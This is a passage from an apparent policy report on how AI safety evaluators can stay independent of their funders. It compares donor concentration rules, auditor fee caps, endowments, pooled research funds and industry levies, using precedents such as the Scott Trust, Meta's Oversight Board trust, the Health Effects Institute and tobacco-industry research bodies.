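The listings could also make the problem easier to solve, because owners of listed shares can usually sell once an initial waiting period ends, whereas shareholders in a private company often have to wait for permission. A donor who sells the shares and puts the proceeds into a broad investment fund has little to lose from a critical report, though loyalty to former colleagues may remain. Evaluators that ask donors what they own could encourage such sales by reporting donors who have sold as a separate category.

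### Limits in tax law and auditing

American tax law tests donor concentration, though for a different purpose. Its public support test separates public charities, which draw on many sources, from private foundations, which usually have one or a few donors. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* traces the test to a 1969 law, which Congress passed amid worries that rich families were using foundations to control businesses and do deals with themselves. A charity that fails the test can keep operating, but under stricter rules. For example, it pays a 1.39% tax on investment income, and its donors can deduct less from their taxable income.

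Under the main version of the test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from governments, the general public and other public charities. The IRS, the American tax authority, counts each private donor's gifts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. It treats spouses, certain other relatives and entities that a donor controls as the same donor. If the five donors in the earlier example were unrelated individuals, each would count for only 2%, so the nonprofit would have 10% public support and fail the main test. A charity funded entirely by equal gifts from private donors would need at least 17 donors to pass. The nonprofit with five donors could still qualify under an alternative test, which requires at least 10% public support and other evidence of public backing, such as a continuing effort to raise money from the public.

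The public support test is weaker than it looks as a safeguard for research. A charity can pass with about two thirds of its money from one person, if the rest comes from small donors. The 2% limit doesn't apply to grants from most other public charities, including the sponsors of donor-advised funds. The law firm Adler & Colvin (2017) gives the extreme case, in which a charity with a single donor is a private foundation if the donor gives directly but a public charity if the donor recommends the same gifts through a donor-advised fund. In a 2017 notice, the IRS considered changing the calculation to stop donors from using such funds to avoid the rules for private foundations, but its instructions for the 2025 tax year still exempt grants from publicly supported charities from the limit.

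The rules for financial auditors come closer to what an AI evaluator needs, because they limit auditors' dependence on the organisation they examine. *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), from IESBA, which sets international ethics standards for accountants, warns that such dependence also leaves an auditor open to intimidation. For clients of wide public interest, such as listed companies and banks, both the international code and European law set the threshold for fees from a single client at 15% of the audit firm's total fees.

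An auditor can keep a client for some years after crossing the 15% threshold. Under the European Union's regulation, an auditor that exceeds it in three consecutive years must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. The committee considers whether a second auditor should review the work before the audit report comes out. If the fees stay above the threshold, the committee decides whether the auditor can stay, for two more years at most. Under the international code, the firm must consider an outside review after two years and give up the client after five. A regulator or professional body can agree to an exception in the public interest, for instance because no other firm could do the audit. For less prominent clients, the code's threshold is 30% over five years, and the remedy is a review instead of a forced exit.

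ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients* explains that the code also has rules on disclosing dependence. If a public interest client has paid more than 15% of an auditor's fees for two years and does not disclose this, the auditor must normally disclose it and give the year it began.

### Whether a cap would suit a research nonprofit

A 15% limit would suit an AI evaluator well if it covered income connected with any one company the evaluator assesses. This should include fees, gifts from employees, and gifts from anyone else whose wealth is mainly in the company's shares. Transluce, which received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees, would be over twice the limit. Under rules like the auditors', it would first need an outside review of any assessment of Anthropic. It would then have several years to find other money before it had to stop assessing the company. That delay matters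 because the field is young, and American tax law makes a similar allowance by giving new charities five years before the public support test applies.

Applying the same 15% limit to every donor would do great harm. A nonprofit would need at least seven donors of nearly equal size, and few small research groups could find that many. The field as a whole would suffer more. Suppose Coefficient Giving provides $70 of every $100 and other funders provide $30. If no organisation could take more than 15% of its income from Coefficient Giving, it could give at most about $5 alongside the others' $30. The field would lose almost two thirds of its money unless other funders gave more. Even a 50% limit would cut the total from $100 to $60.

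The case for a universal limit is also weaker in principle. Coefficient Giving may have strong views about AI, but most of its grantees do not audit Coefficient Giving. A dominant philanthropist mainly influences which questions researchers study. A nonprofit can reduce that influence through unrestricted grants and longer commitments while it looks for other donors. A sensible policy would set a firm limit on money linked to the companies under assessment and a published target for other donors, such as no more than half of a nonprofit's funding from any one of them.

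### What more donors cost

Researchers have studied for decades whether nonprofits do better with varied income. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, Mark Hager and ChiaKo Hung describe their 2019 meta-analysis of this research. Diversification sometimes helped financial health, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm. The results differed partly because the studies measured different things, from revenue growth to survival.

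Individual studies show why a simple rule about diversification is unlikely to hold. *Revenue composition and financial health*, a study of 11,335 American emergency health and humanitarian nonprofits from 2003 to 2020, found that diversification worsened their finances. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* warns against assuming that varied income is steadier, or that steadier income means lower revenue. Choi's University of Georgia dissertation found that diversification made revenue steadier in normal times, but that the benefit shrank in recessions. Choi's finding is the most worrying for AI safety, because a fall in technology shares could shrink several donors' fortunes at once.

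These studies provide little evidence about independence, however. They measure finances, and none tested whether a varied income made an organisation more willing to publish unwelcome results. They also mostly compare types of income, such as donations, government contracts and sales. By that standard, a laboratory with grants from ten unrelated foundations would count as concentrated, although no single foundation could threaten it. Hager and Hung think diversification can give a nonprofit more freedom to make its own decisions, but they leave open whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one.

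Having many donors adds administrative work because each funder has its own application, reporting dates and restrictions. If a typical grant takes two weeks of a director's time each year, ten grants take 20 weeks, which a group of five researchers can hardly spare. Donors may also give less once they know that others are giving, a problem that Hager and Hung call crowd-out.

Looking for other donors can also leave good work unfunded. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, a staff member said that organisations the funder rates highly still have funding gaps partly because they are trying to diversify and money from other sources is scarcer. Such a group may have to postpone hiring or research even when Coefficient Giving has offered to fund it. This drawback of seeking independence is greatest for groups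 whose work few other funders understand.

Adding donors can add outside influences on a nonprofit's agenda. If five funders each pay for a project of their own choosing, the nonprofit may have no money left for a question that none of them likes. Unrestricted gifts avoid much of this problem. Donors can still share dislikes, particularly in a small field where many of them know one another, so a controversial report might offend several at once.

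Having more funders also raises the risk that a harmful project gets funded, because if any funder can back a project alone, only one needs to misjudge it. Lewars acknowledges this problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, and recommends a handful of large, professional funders who compare notes. That would probably prevent some bad grants, but it can also lead the funders to turn against the same grantee. They could limit this danger by sharing evidence of harm or fraud but not their opinions of a group's conclusions.

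For a small research group, two or three unrelated funders and a larger reserve may be worth more than a long list of donors. If the nonprofit in the earlier example had a year's spending in the bank instead of six months', it could lose its 40% donor and carry on unchanged for two and a half years.

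## Endowments and irrevocable gifts

A large enough reserve becomes an endowment, which is invested capital whose returns pay for an organisation's work. An endowed evaluator never has to ask its donor for another grant, so the donor cannot punish an unwelcome finding by refusing one. But the donor has chosen what the money is for, and often who manages it and what assets it consists of. Those choices can affect the research long after the donor's last payment.

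### What an endowment costs

To pay for research indefinitely, a fund has to earn at least as much as it pays out, after inflation. The size it needs is simple to work out:

fund needed = annual spending / payout rate

An evaluator that spends $10 million a year needs $250 million at a payout rate of 4%, or $200 million at 5%. The smaller fund needs a higher rate of return to last. The University of Edinburgh's *2024-25 Endowment Report* (2026) gives a typical aim for a permanent fund, to maintain the capital in real terms while providing a yearly income.

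A spend-down fund uses up its capital as well as its returns, so it can be much smaller. Suppose an evaluator has $100 million, earns 5% and spends $10 million a year. In the first year the fund earns $5 million and shrinks to $95 million. In the second it earns only $4.75 million and shrinks to $89.75 million. The decline speeds up, and the money runs out after about 14 years. For a starting fund F, annual spending S and a return of r, the number of years is:

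n = −ln(1 − rF/S) / ln(1 + r)

Here rF/S is 0.5, because the returns initially cover half the spending. If they covered all of it, the fund would be permanent.

The fund lasts 14 years only if the 5% return is on top of inflation. If the 5% includes inflation and costs rise by 3% a year, the fund lasts about 11 years. If competition for AI researchers pushes costs up by 5% a year, the returns only offset the increase, and the fund lasts ten years.

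A donor can instead pledge $10 million a year for ten years, or $100 million in total. At a 5% return, about $77 million paid up front would fund the same ten years, so the two options cost the donor the same in today's money. By paying at once, the donor mainly gives up the chance to stop. A donor whose wealth is tied up in unsold shares may have no choice but to pledge, but one with cash has little financial reason to prefer it.

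| | Permanent fund | Spend-down fund | Multi-year pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of $10 million a year | $200–250 million at the start | $100 million at the start, for about 14 years | $10 million each year |
| Donor's power over later spending | None, unless the terms reserve some | None, unless the terms reserve some | Can delay, cut or stop payments if the contract allows it |
| When the pressure to please a donor returns | Never, if returns hold up | In the last few years | Before any conditional payment, and as the pledge ends |
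| Main financial risk | Poor returns or rising costs | The same, with less time to recover | The donor's fortune or goodwill |

### The terms that decide who has control

An irrevocable gift is one that the donor cannot legally take back. This protects money the recipient has already received, but it doesn't oblige the donor to give more. The donor can also keep a good deal of power over how the recipient uses the gift.

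A donor can still influence an irrevocable gift through its stated purpose. A fund "to study whether AI models deceive their users" leaves the answer open, whereas a fund "to promote the safe adoption of AI agents" assumes that adoption is the right goal. The trustees, who are legally responsible for the fund, matter just as much. A donor that can appoint and dismiss them can change the fund's direction without taking back the money. Trustees who choose their own successors are more independent of the donor, though they may choose their friends.

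If the donor pays in instalments, each payment should depend on facts that an outsider could check, such as whether the charity still exists and has filed its accounts. A condition such as "satisfactory progress" lets the donor veto each payment.

Somebody must also be able to enforce the terms. In the United States, a state's attorney general usually does this for charities, and outsiders often can't sue. *Depu et al v. Oath Holdings, Inc. et al* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows how long a dispute can last when the paperwork is unclear. Under a 2007 settlement, a foundation received $17.3 million for humanitarian and legal assistance to certain people. The plaintiffs argued that this made the money a charitable trust, which would oblige the foundation to use it for that purpose. An appeals court found the argument plausible because the agreement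 identified a trustee, some property and a charitable purpose, but the parties were still in court 15 years after the settlement. A donor to safety research could avoid this argument by stating that the gift creates a trust and naming who may enforce it.

### The Scott Trust and The Guardian

In 1936 John Scott, whose family owned the newspaper that is now The Guardian, gave the business to a trust. Its successor, a company called the Scott Trust, exists to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. According to the Scott Trust (2025), it is the sole shareholder of Guardian Media Group, which publishes the journalism, and of a separate company that controls the endowment.

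The endowment began in 2007, when the group sold a minority stake in Trader Media Group, a publisher of car advertisements, and set aside £200 million of the proceeds. The Scott Trust started investing the money in a diversified portfolio in mid-2008, during the financial crisis (Scott Trust, 2017). Investment growth and further injections of cash increased the fund to £1,276.9 million by March 2024 (Scott Trust Endowment, 2024). Its target is a long-term return of inflation plus 5% (Scott Trust Endowment, 2025). If it meets that target, it could spend about £64 million a year without shrinking in real terms.

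This is probably the best of the three precedents because there is no outside donor left to please. The body that owns the capital exists to protect the newspaper, and its money no longer depends mainly on one company. The arrangement would be hard to copy because few research groups own anything like the profitable car-advertising business that was sold to fund it.

Even The Guardian does not rely on its endowment alone. In its *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), the trust's chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, writes that the trust believes the publishing business can be financially self-sustaining. The paper still earns money from advertisers, so it also needs the usual separation between advertising and editorial staff. But because its owner has more than £1 billion, the paper can afford to lose an angry advertiser, and an evaluator with a much smaller fund could likewise afford to lose an angry client.

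### Meta's trust for the Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, is a close precedent for an AI company that wants to pay for its own independent evaluator. Harris (2019) announced in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* that the company, then called Facebook, would put $130 million into a trust under Delaware law. The money was meant to last about six years.

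Meta added to the Oversight Board's funding in less than three years, committing another $150 million in July 2022. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) describes this as a three-year commitment. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that in 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 Meta added enough to fund the Board through 2028, but *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the amount was not disclosed. The 2022 commitment averaged $50 million a year, so the minimum Meta promised in 2024 was 40% lower.

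The trust agreement, which the Oversight Board (2025) publishes, gives the Board some real protection. Meta cannot take back its contributions, and the trustees can release money for the Board's work without asking the company. Meta also cannot dismiss Board members. According to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), only the trustees can remove a member, and they can do so for breaking the code of conduct but not for the member's decisions about content.

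Meta has kept more control over the trustees themselves. It appoints them, and each receives $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. Meta can make a trustee resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of a term or early in the next one. The first term lasts two years and later terms last three, so these periods recur every few years and give a trustee who wants to keep the post a reason not to upset Meta.

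Meta must also approve the yearly investment plan, the sale of the trust's assets and any changes to the agreement. It can demand the assets back if it replaces them with others of equal value. This unusual power exists for tax reasons, and the trustees must check the valuation, but it apparently lets Meta swap cash for listed shares. The agreement also frees the trustees from the normal duty to diversify. Business Law Today (2019) explains that Delaware law lets the creator of such a trust alter or, in some cases, remove trustees' duties to promote the trust's purpose.

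The trust's biggest weakness is that Meta does not have to add any more money, apart from covering certain insurance premiums if the trust runs short. The Board spends the fund down, so it needs Meta's goodwill every few years. So far it has kept its funding despite criticising the company, and Meta renewed that funding the year after the Board's 2025 rebuke of its fact-checking overhaul. That is encouraging, although outsiders cannot tell whether the Board softened other criticisms. The trust also does not guarantee that Meta will bring questions to the Board. In May 2022 Meta withdrew a request for the Board's advice on content about Russia's war in Ukraine, and the trust gave the Board no power to make the company ask again.

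### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International pledged to pay this foundation about $80 million a year. Meyer (2017) noted in *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight* that the company was the only contributor. The foundation's president, Derek Yach, said that strict safeguards prevented the industry from influencing the foundation's research.

The pledge agreement gave the company influence over the subject of the foundation's research. The foundation's purpose was to support research on alternatives to cigarettes and on "tobacco harm reduction", which largely means moving smokers to other nicotine products. Philip Morris International sold such products, and it had to keep paying only while the foundation left this purpose unchanged and worked exclusively towards it. Tobacco Tactics, a website run by University of Bath researchers who monitor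 the industry, cites an analysis by the McCabe Centre, a legal research body. According to the analysis, the foundation could have lost the whole unpaid balance if it had switched to, say, preventing people from taking up nicotine at all.

Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019), in *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, found loopholes in the foundation's governing documents, especially on conflicts of interest. They also argued that better documents could not have made the foundation independent, because Philip Morris International and the foundation's future president had settled its purpose and leadership in private.

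The payments soon fell, from $45 million in 2020 to $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. The foundation and the company had amended the pledge in September 2020 to allow lower payments. BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021) pointed out that the same amendment changed a promise that the foundation would be free from the company's "influence" to say "improper influence". Only the foundation had an obvious right to enforce the contract, and it had no income besides the company's payments.

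There is no sign that the company cut its payments to punish an unwelcome finding, and the research seems to have given it little cause to. In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) collected more than 700 items over four years and found that the research stayed within the narrow field the pledge set. They also found similarities to earlier industry campaigns, such as work that drew attention away from the industry's part in causing harm. The study did not compare the foundation with foundations that had different funders, and Gilmore has received money from a Bloomberg Philanthropies programme that opposes the tobacco industry, but anyone can check the restriction on subject matter by reading the pledge.

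In 2023 the company ended the pledge with a final $122.5 million, on top of that year's $17.5 million. By then it had paid $407 million of the promised $960 million. The foundation's new chief executive, Cliff Douglas, said he had made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024). The final payment in effect turned a conditional pledge into a spend-down fund, which made the foundation more independent.

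It did little for the foundation's reputation. The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking and says it does not accept tobacco money, but the World Health Organization still refuses to work with it. Douglas had planned to find new funders outside the industry, but Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* reports that the foundation's 2025 tax return listed one new contribution, of $5,585. Its assets fell from about $129.3 million to $115.4 million that year. At that rate, they would last roughly eight more years. An AI company that wants people to trust an evaluator it has endowed should therefore give up control at the start, because giving it up six years later may be too late to earn that trust.

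### Large gifts to AI safety

The best-known gift of this kind in AI safety came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave a large holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), he expected the institute to get between $10 million and $25 million for it. The institute got roughly $500 million and turned towards political advocacy.

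At a 4% payout, $500 million would support $20 million of spending a year indefinitely. The gift was a windfall from an asset that could easily have collapsed, so other organisations can't plan on anything similar. Because the institute sold the tokens, it could use the money whatever happened to their value or to Buterin's opinion of its work.

Evaluators are now raising enough for substantial spend-down funds. METR's $71 million of commitments in 2026 would support spending of $10 million a year for about nine years if it had all the money at the start and earned 5% a year. METR may well spend faster, given what it has to pay researchers. The independence these commitments provide also depends on whether the donors are legally bound to pay.

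### Endowments in AI company shares

An endowment can free an evaluator from its donor but leave it financially dependent on the company it evaluates. Suppose an Anthropic shareholder gives an evaluator $250 million in Anthropic shares, and the evaluator keeps them. If it then publishes a report that reduces the share price by 20%, it loses $50 million, or five years' spending at $10 million a year. The evaluator now has the same conflict of interest as a donor whose fortune is linked to the company, even if no donor threatens it.

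The OpenAI Foundation is the extreme case. It controls OpenAI and received a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor, wrote that the stake will be worth more as the company succeeds, and presented this as a benefit for philanthropy. It does benefit philanthropy, but it also means that a safety finding that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $1.3 billion. That is more than the $1 billion the foundation has promised to give away in a year, and several times what it is expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

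The stake is also hard to spend. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of the value is on paper, as a 26% stake in OpenAI's business. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called an early $40.5 million round of grants "an embarrassingly small amount". To pay out 4% of $130 billion, or $5.2 billion a year, the foundation would probably have to sell shares.

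The foundation could hardly sell everything at once, but the organisations it funds don't have to share its exposure to OpenAI's share price. A cash grant already received keeps its value if the shares fall. An evaluator that receives shares can sell them as soon as the law and the company allow, and the gift agreement should let it do so without the donor's permission. Meta's trust would not meet this condition, because its trustee needs Meta's consent to sell assets.

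### Objections to endowments

Endowments leave money idle when the need may be urgent. A $250 million permanent fund would take more than 40% of what the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025, but would pay for only $10 million of research in its first year. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within a decade has little reason to save for research in 2080. This is a convincing argument against permanent funds for most safety organisations, but a much weaker one against spend-down funds. A 14-year fund costs less than half as much and concentrates spending in the years such a donor cares about. Its trustees could have the power to spend faster in an emergency, provided they, not the donor, decide what counts as one.

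Endowed organisations may also become complacent. Grant renewals let funders influence findings, but they also let funders stop paying for bad research. An evaluator with 14 years of money could publish careless work for most of that time. Independent reviewers could assess its methods every three or four years and publish their conclusions, and the trustees could replace the leadership if the work was poor. The Oversight Board's rule on dismissals is a good model. Trustees should be able to dismiss leaders for misconduct or incompetence, but not for reaching conclusions the trustees dislike.

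The last worry is that the organisation will drift from its purpose. Buterin's gift funded far more political advocacy than a donor expecting a $25 million grant would have had in mind. Some donors would call that drift, while others would see a sensible response to a fast-changing problem. A strict purpose clause prevents such changes, but it can also confine researchers to questions that suit the donor, as the tobacco foundation shows. A narrow purpose would also soon be out of date in AI. It seems better for the clause to specify the kind of work, such as testing AI models and publishing the results, and leave the choice of questions to the researchers. The clause could let a large majority of the trustees change the purpose if necessary, without the donor's consent.

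## Pooled research funds and industry levies

An endowment requires a donor who can pay for many years of research at once and is willing to give up control of the money. A pooled fund is easier to start because several payers each contribute a smaller sum. The money goes to a body that none of them is meant to control, and that body chooses the researchers. AI companies already contribute to at least two such funds for safety research. In some other industries, the law requires companies to contribute.

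### How pooling works

Suppose ten companies each pay $1 million a year into a fund that gives $500,000 to each of 20 research teams, and one team publishes a study that embarrasses one of the companies. If the company funded that team directly, it could end the whole grant. As a member of the pool, it can only withdraw its own $1 million. That would cost each team $50,000 on average, and the team that published the study need not lose more than the others.

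Pooling moves some of the pressure to the fund's manager. If ten companies contribute equally and the manager expects three to leave after another embarrassing study, the fund stands to lose 30% of its budget, and the manager may quietly prefer proposals less likely to embarrass the companies in the next round. Self-censorship can therefore persist even if no company ever speaks to a grantee.

How well a pool protects research independence depends on who pays, who sets the topics, who picks the grantees, whether the payers learn of or approve the choices, and whether they can stop paying. A weakness in any one can undermine the other protections. For example, a company that has no say over grantees but helps set the topics can still keep an awkward question off the list.

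### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that studies air pollution, is probably the best model. It grew out of a dispute between vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). From 1977 the Clean Air Act required the companies to test the health effects of their emissions. HEI's then president, Dan Greenbaum, called the result "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022). The EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives looked for a way to produce research that both sides could trust, and HEI opened in 1980.

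The EPA and the vehicle industry typically provide balanced funding for the Health Effects Institute (HEI), according to its *HEI Sponsors*. The EPA contributed $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve HEI's board, so the board isn't wholly independent of its funders, but neither side can fill it with allies. The board appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors. The research committee selects studies by competition, and a separate review committee examines the results. This separation is useful because people who chose a study have some reason to judge it favorably.

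HEI's researchers are free to publish in journals, but they must also write a full report of every analysis they performed, and HEI can inspect all the underlying data. HEI publishes both positive and negative results, with the review committee's commentary. It takes no position on policy, because its board worried that people would read later findings as a defence of positions it had already taken.

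HEI's sponsors keep some influence over what it studies. Every five years, HEI writes a research plan to answer questions that matter to them and to others, and its funding comes up for renewal at the same time. HEI has still funded research that could hurt the vehicle industry. Greenbaum describes three teams studying the effects of very low levels of pollution on 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. Evidence of harm at those levels would strengthen the case for tighter limits.

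HEI also handled a dispute over two studies linking air pollution to earlier death, Harvard's Six Cities study and one using American Cancer Society data. The EPA, industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis, and HEI organised a complete and independent one with access to all the data. If either the EPA or the companies had commissioned it alone, the other could have dismissed a result that went against its position on regulation. Because both had asked for it from a body they jointly funded, either would have found it hard to reject the result.

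The opposed interests of HEI's funders matter more than their number. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, counted 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers among them. If the EPA had paid half the budget and the manufacturers had split the rest equally, HEI would have had about 3.8 effective donors. It would have had only two if donors were grouped by interest, but a regulator and the companies it regulates are unlikely to want the same wrong answer.

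### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a formally similar pool, which became known as the Council for Tobacco Research. Cigarette makers paid in proportion to their market shares, and a scientific advisory board of respected researchers reviewed grant applications. By the time it stopped funding research in 1999, the council had spent about $317 million on 1,335 grants and some research contracts.

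From about 1966 the companies also used the council to pay for "special projects", which the scientific board did not review. Harmon McAllister, once the council's vice president, described the procedure in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his written testimony for the defence in a federal racketeering case against the companies. Someone would bring a proposal to the council's scientific director and, if the director approved, take it to the participating companies' chief lawyers for their approval. The scientist applied for the money only after both had approved, and the council then sent a letter of approval.

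McAllister counted 120 special projects costing about $18 million, just under 6% of what the council spent through its ordinary programme. He denied that they were secret, pointing out that the scientific board had heard about the plan in December 1965. But the minutes of that meeting describe projects begun "at the discretion of the scientific staff" and do not mention lawyers. The council also left special projects out of its annual reports and press releases. It told the scientists to credit their funding to a "Special Project" so that nobody would confuse it with the board's grants, though some of the published papers did not mention the council.

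Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* cites a 1978 memo in which Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote that special projects were partly meant to find "scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses". *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of internal company papers, concluded that scientific merit had played little role in the choice of outside projects. Although McAllister was testifying for the companies, his account of the procedure supports the main criticism, that lawyers could approve research the scientific board never assessed.

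The ordinary grants are harder to judge, because the companies had plainly not bought the grantees' opinions. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues surveyed the council's grantees for *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* (1991) and found that the vast majority thought smoking caused serious disease. According to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, 93% of those surveyed strongly believed that smoking caused most lung cancer deaths.

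They may not have needed to, because much of the research posed little threat to cigarettes. In 1994 the council's head told Congress that no more than 10% of its grants had anything to do with smoking or tobacco. McAllister replied that this referred to work such as experiments with smoke, which scientists had largely finished decades earlier, and that basic biology was relevant too. He cited a $120,000 grant to Harold Varmus, later a Nobel laureate, for research on genes that promote tumours. That research was clearly worthwhile, but it also let the companies present themselves as still searching for the causes of cancer while they denied that anyone had proved the case against smoking. In *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, Warner (1991) noted that the scientific board had never publicly opposed the industry's position.

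The companies disbanded the council under a 1998 legal settlement with American states. According to *Old ways, new means*, they then started separate research programmes, some of which concealed or played down the companies' involvement.

### Levies that companies cannot leave

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, so a company cannot threaten to stop paying because it dislikes a study. Britain's gambling levy replaced a voluntary system with the same purpose, under which gambling companies had to give something towards research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm but decided how much. The Irish Times' *UK gambling firms face £120m tax for anti-addiction measures* (2024) reported that the charity GambleAware received £49.5 million in donations in the year to March 2024, including £46.6 million from four companies. Any of the four could probably have left a serious gap in the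 charity's budget by giving less.

The levy began on 6 April 2025. Each licence holder pays between 0.1% and 1.1% of its gross gambling yield, the money it keeps after paying out winnings but before deducting operating costs. Lewis Silkin's *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced* (2024) explains that the rates reflect the costs and associated harm of each type of gambling. A business on the top rate with a yield of £50 million would owe £550,000. If it paid late or not at all, it would lose its licence, according to Harris Hagan's *White Paper Series*.

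In its first year the levy raised just under £120 million. A ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025) allots 20% of the money, or just under £24 million, to a gambling research programme at UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for Britain's public research councils. The gambling regulator collects the levy, and the government sets its overall direction. An advisory panel includes people from public health, research and local government, and people with experience of gambling harm. CMS's *UK Government's 2025 Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators* does not list the industry among the panel's members.

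The levy has not ended the argument over research topics. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* reported that academics and campaigners had criticised plans for a £10 million research centre because they feared it would ask researchers to study questions that suited betting companies. A levy also gives the government more power over the agenda, and a government that taxes gambling has its own financial interest in the industry. The research budget depends on the industry's takings too, so if research led to rules that cut gambling by 10%, the levy would raise about 10% less. But this gives researchers a much weaker incentive to avoid unwelcome results than the threat of losing a grant, because the loss would be spread across the whole programme instead of falling on the team responsible.

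Italy uses a levy to pay for drug trials that companies have little reason to run. Drug companies pay the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) a percentage of what they spend on promotion, excluding staff costs. AIFA's *Independent clinical research* explains that a share of a 5% contribution funds studies by researchers with no commercial aim at Italian institutions. AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution* shows that the total charge has since risen to 7%. A company that spent €10 million on promotion in 2024 therefore owed €700,000 by 30 April 2025, though only part of that was for research. Companies report their own spending, so the size of the fund depends partly on whether they report it honestly.

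AIFA sets the topics. Its 2025 call for proposals covered antimicrobial resistance and precision medicine, and the programme also supports studies of drugs for rare diseases and direct comparisons between medicines. Comparisons are a good use of a levy because companies have a reason to avoid tests that may show their drug is worse than a rival's. Most safeguards protect researchers who are already studying something, but Italy's levy can also fund studies that nobody would otherwise have started.

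### Pools for AI safety

The AI companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. They also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The other contributors are the investor Jaan Tallinn and three foundations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

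At first the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described this as independent administration. The first grants went to researchers the fund had approached, and the fund would pay only for research on models already deployed. That excluded tests of models still in development or used only internally.

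Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum has managed the fund directly since then. The forum, which the companies founded to represent them, now controls the money they gave for independent research. Meridian's closure is an innocent reason for the change, but the forum could have looked for another outside administrator.

In December 2025 the fund announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. It had invited proposals in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or state whether the companies saw or approved the list. Some of the projects could well produce results the companies would dislike. SecureBio, for example, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale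 harm. There is no sign that any company interfered, but outsiders have little way to check. The forum plans to spend the rest of the money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, so whoever defines the bottlenecks will largely determine what gets funded.

Apollo Research also received one of the grants, to build tools that detect scheming by AI agents. Apollo's rules exclude grants from organisations that it evaluates. A grant from a pool is slightly different because no single company awarded it, but pooling can make company money look more independent than it is, and this pool contains money from companies whose models Apollo tests.

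Grantees could deal with this by tracing the money through the pool, multiplying the pool's share of their income by each company's share of the pool. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. OpenAI's share is therefore about a fifth. A laboratory that got half its income from the Alignment Project would indirectly get about 10% of its income from OpenAI, below the 15% threshold that auditors use for a single client.

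OpenAI published no conditions on which projects the fund should choose. It says its money pays for additional projects that experts had already vetted and does not influence the selection process. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power and expert support.

Contributing after the reviewers have finished their ranking is a good safeguard, because a company can't then change the ranking, and other funds could easily copy it. But it protects only the current round, because the institute may hope that OpenAI will contribute to the next one. The institute also tests AI companies' models, so it is raising research money from companies that it may need to criticise. The topics, which range from cryptography to cognitive science, reduce the danger somewhat, because a theorem about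 how to supervise AI systems is less likely to embarrass a particular company than a test of its latest model.

Philanthropic pools, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, usually put less distance between donor and researcher. Their advisers can bring expertise that a donor lacks and spare grantees from pleasing each donor personally. But a donor who acts on a recommendation knows who will receive the money and can refuse. Grantees also have little security until the money arrives, as shown by the recommendation that the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew in October 2026. That fund's main donor, Tallinn, also contributes to the AI Safety Fund, so a nonprofit funded by both has fewer independent donors than its list of funders suggests.

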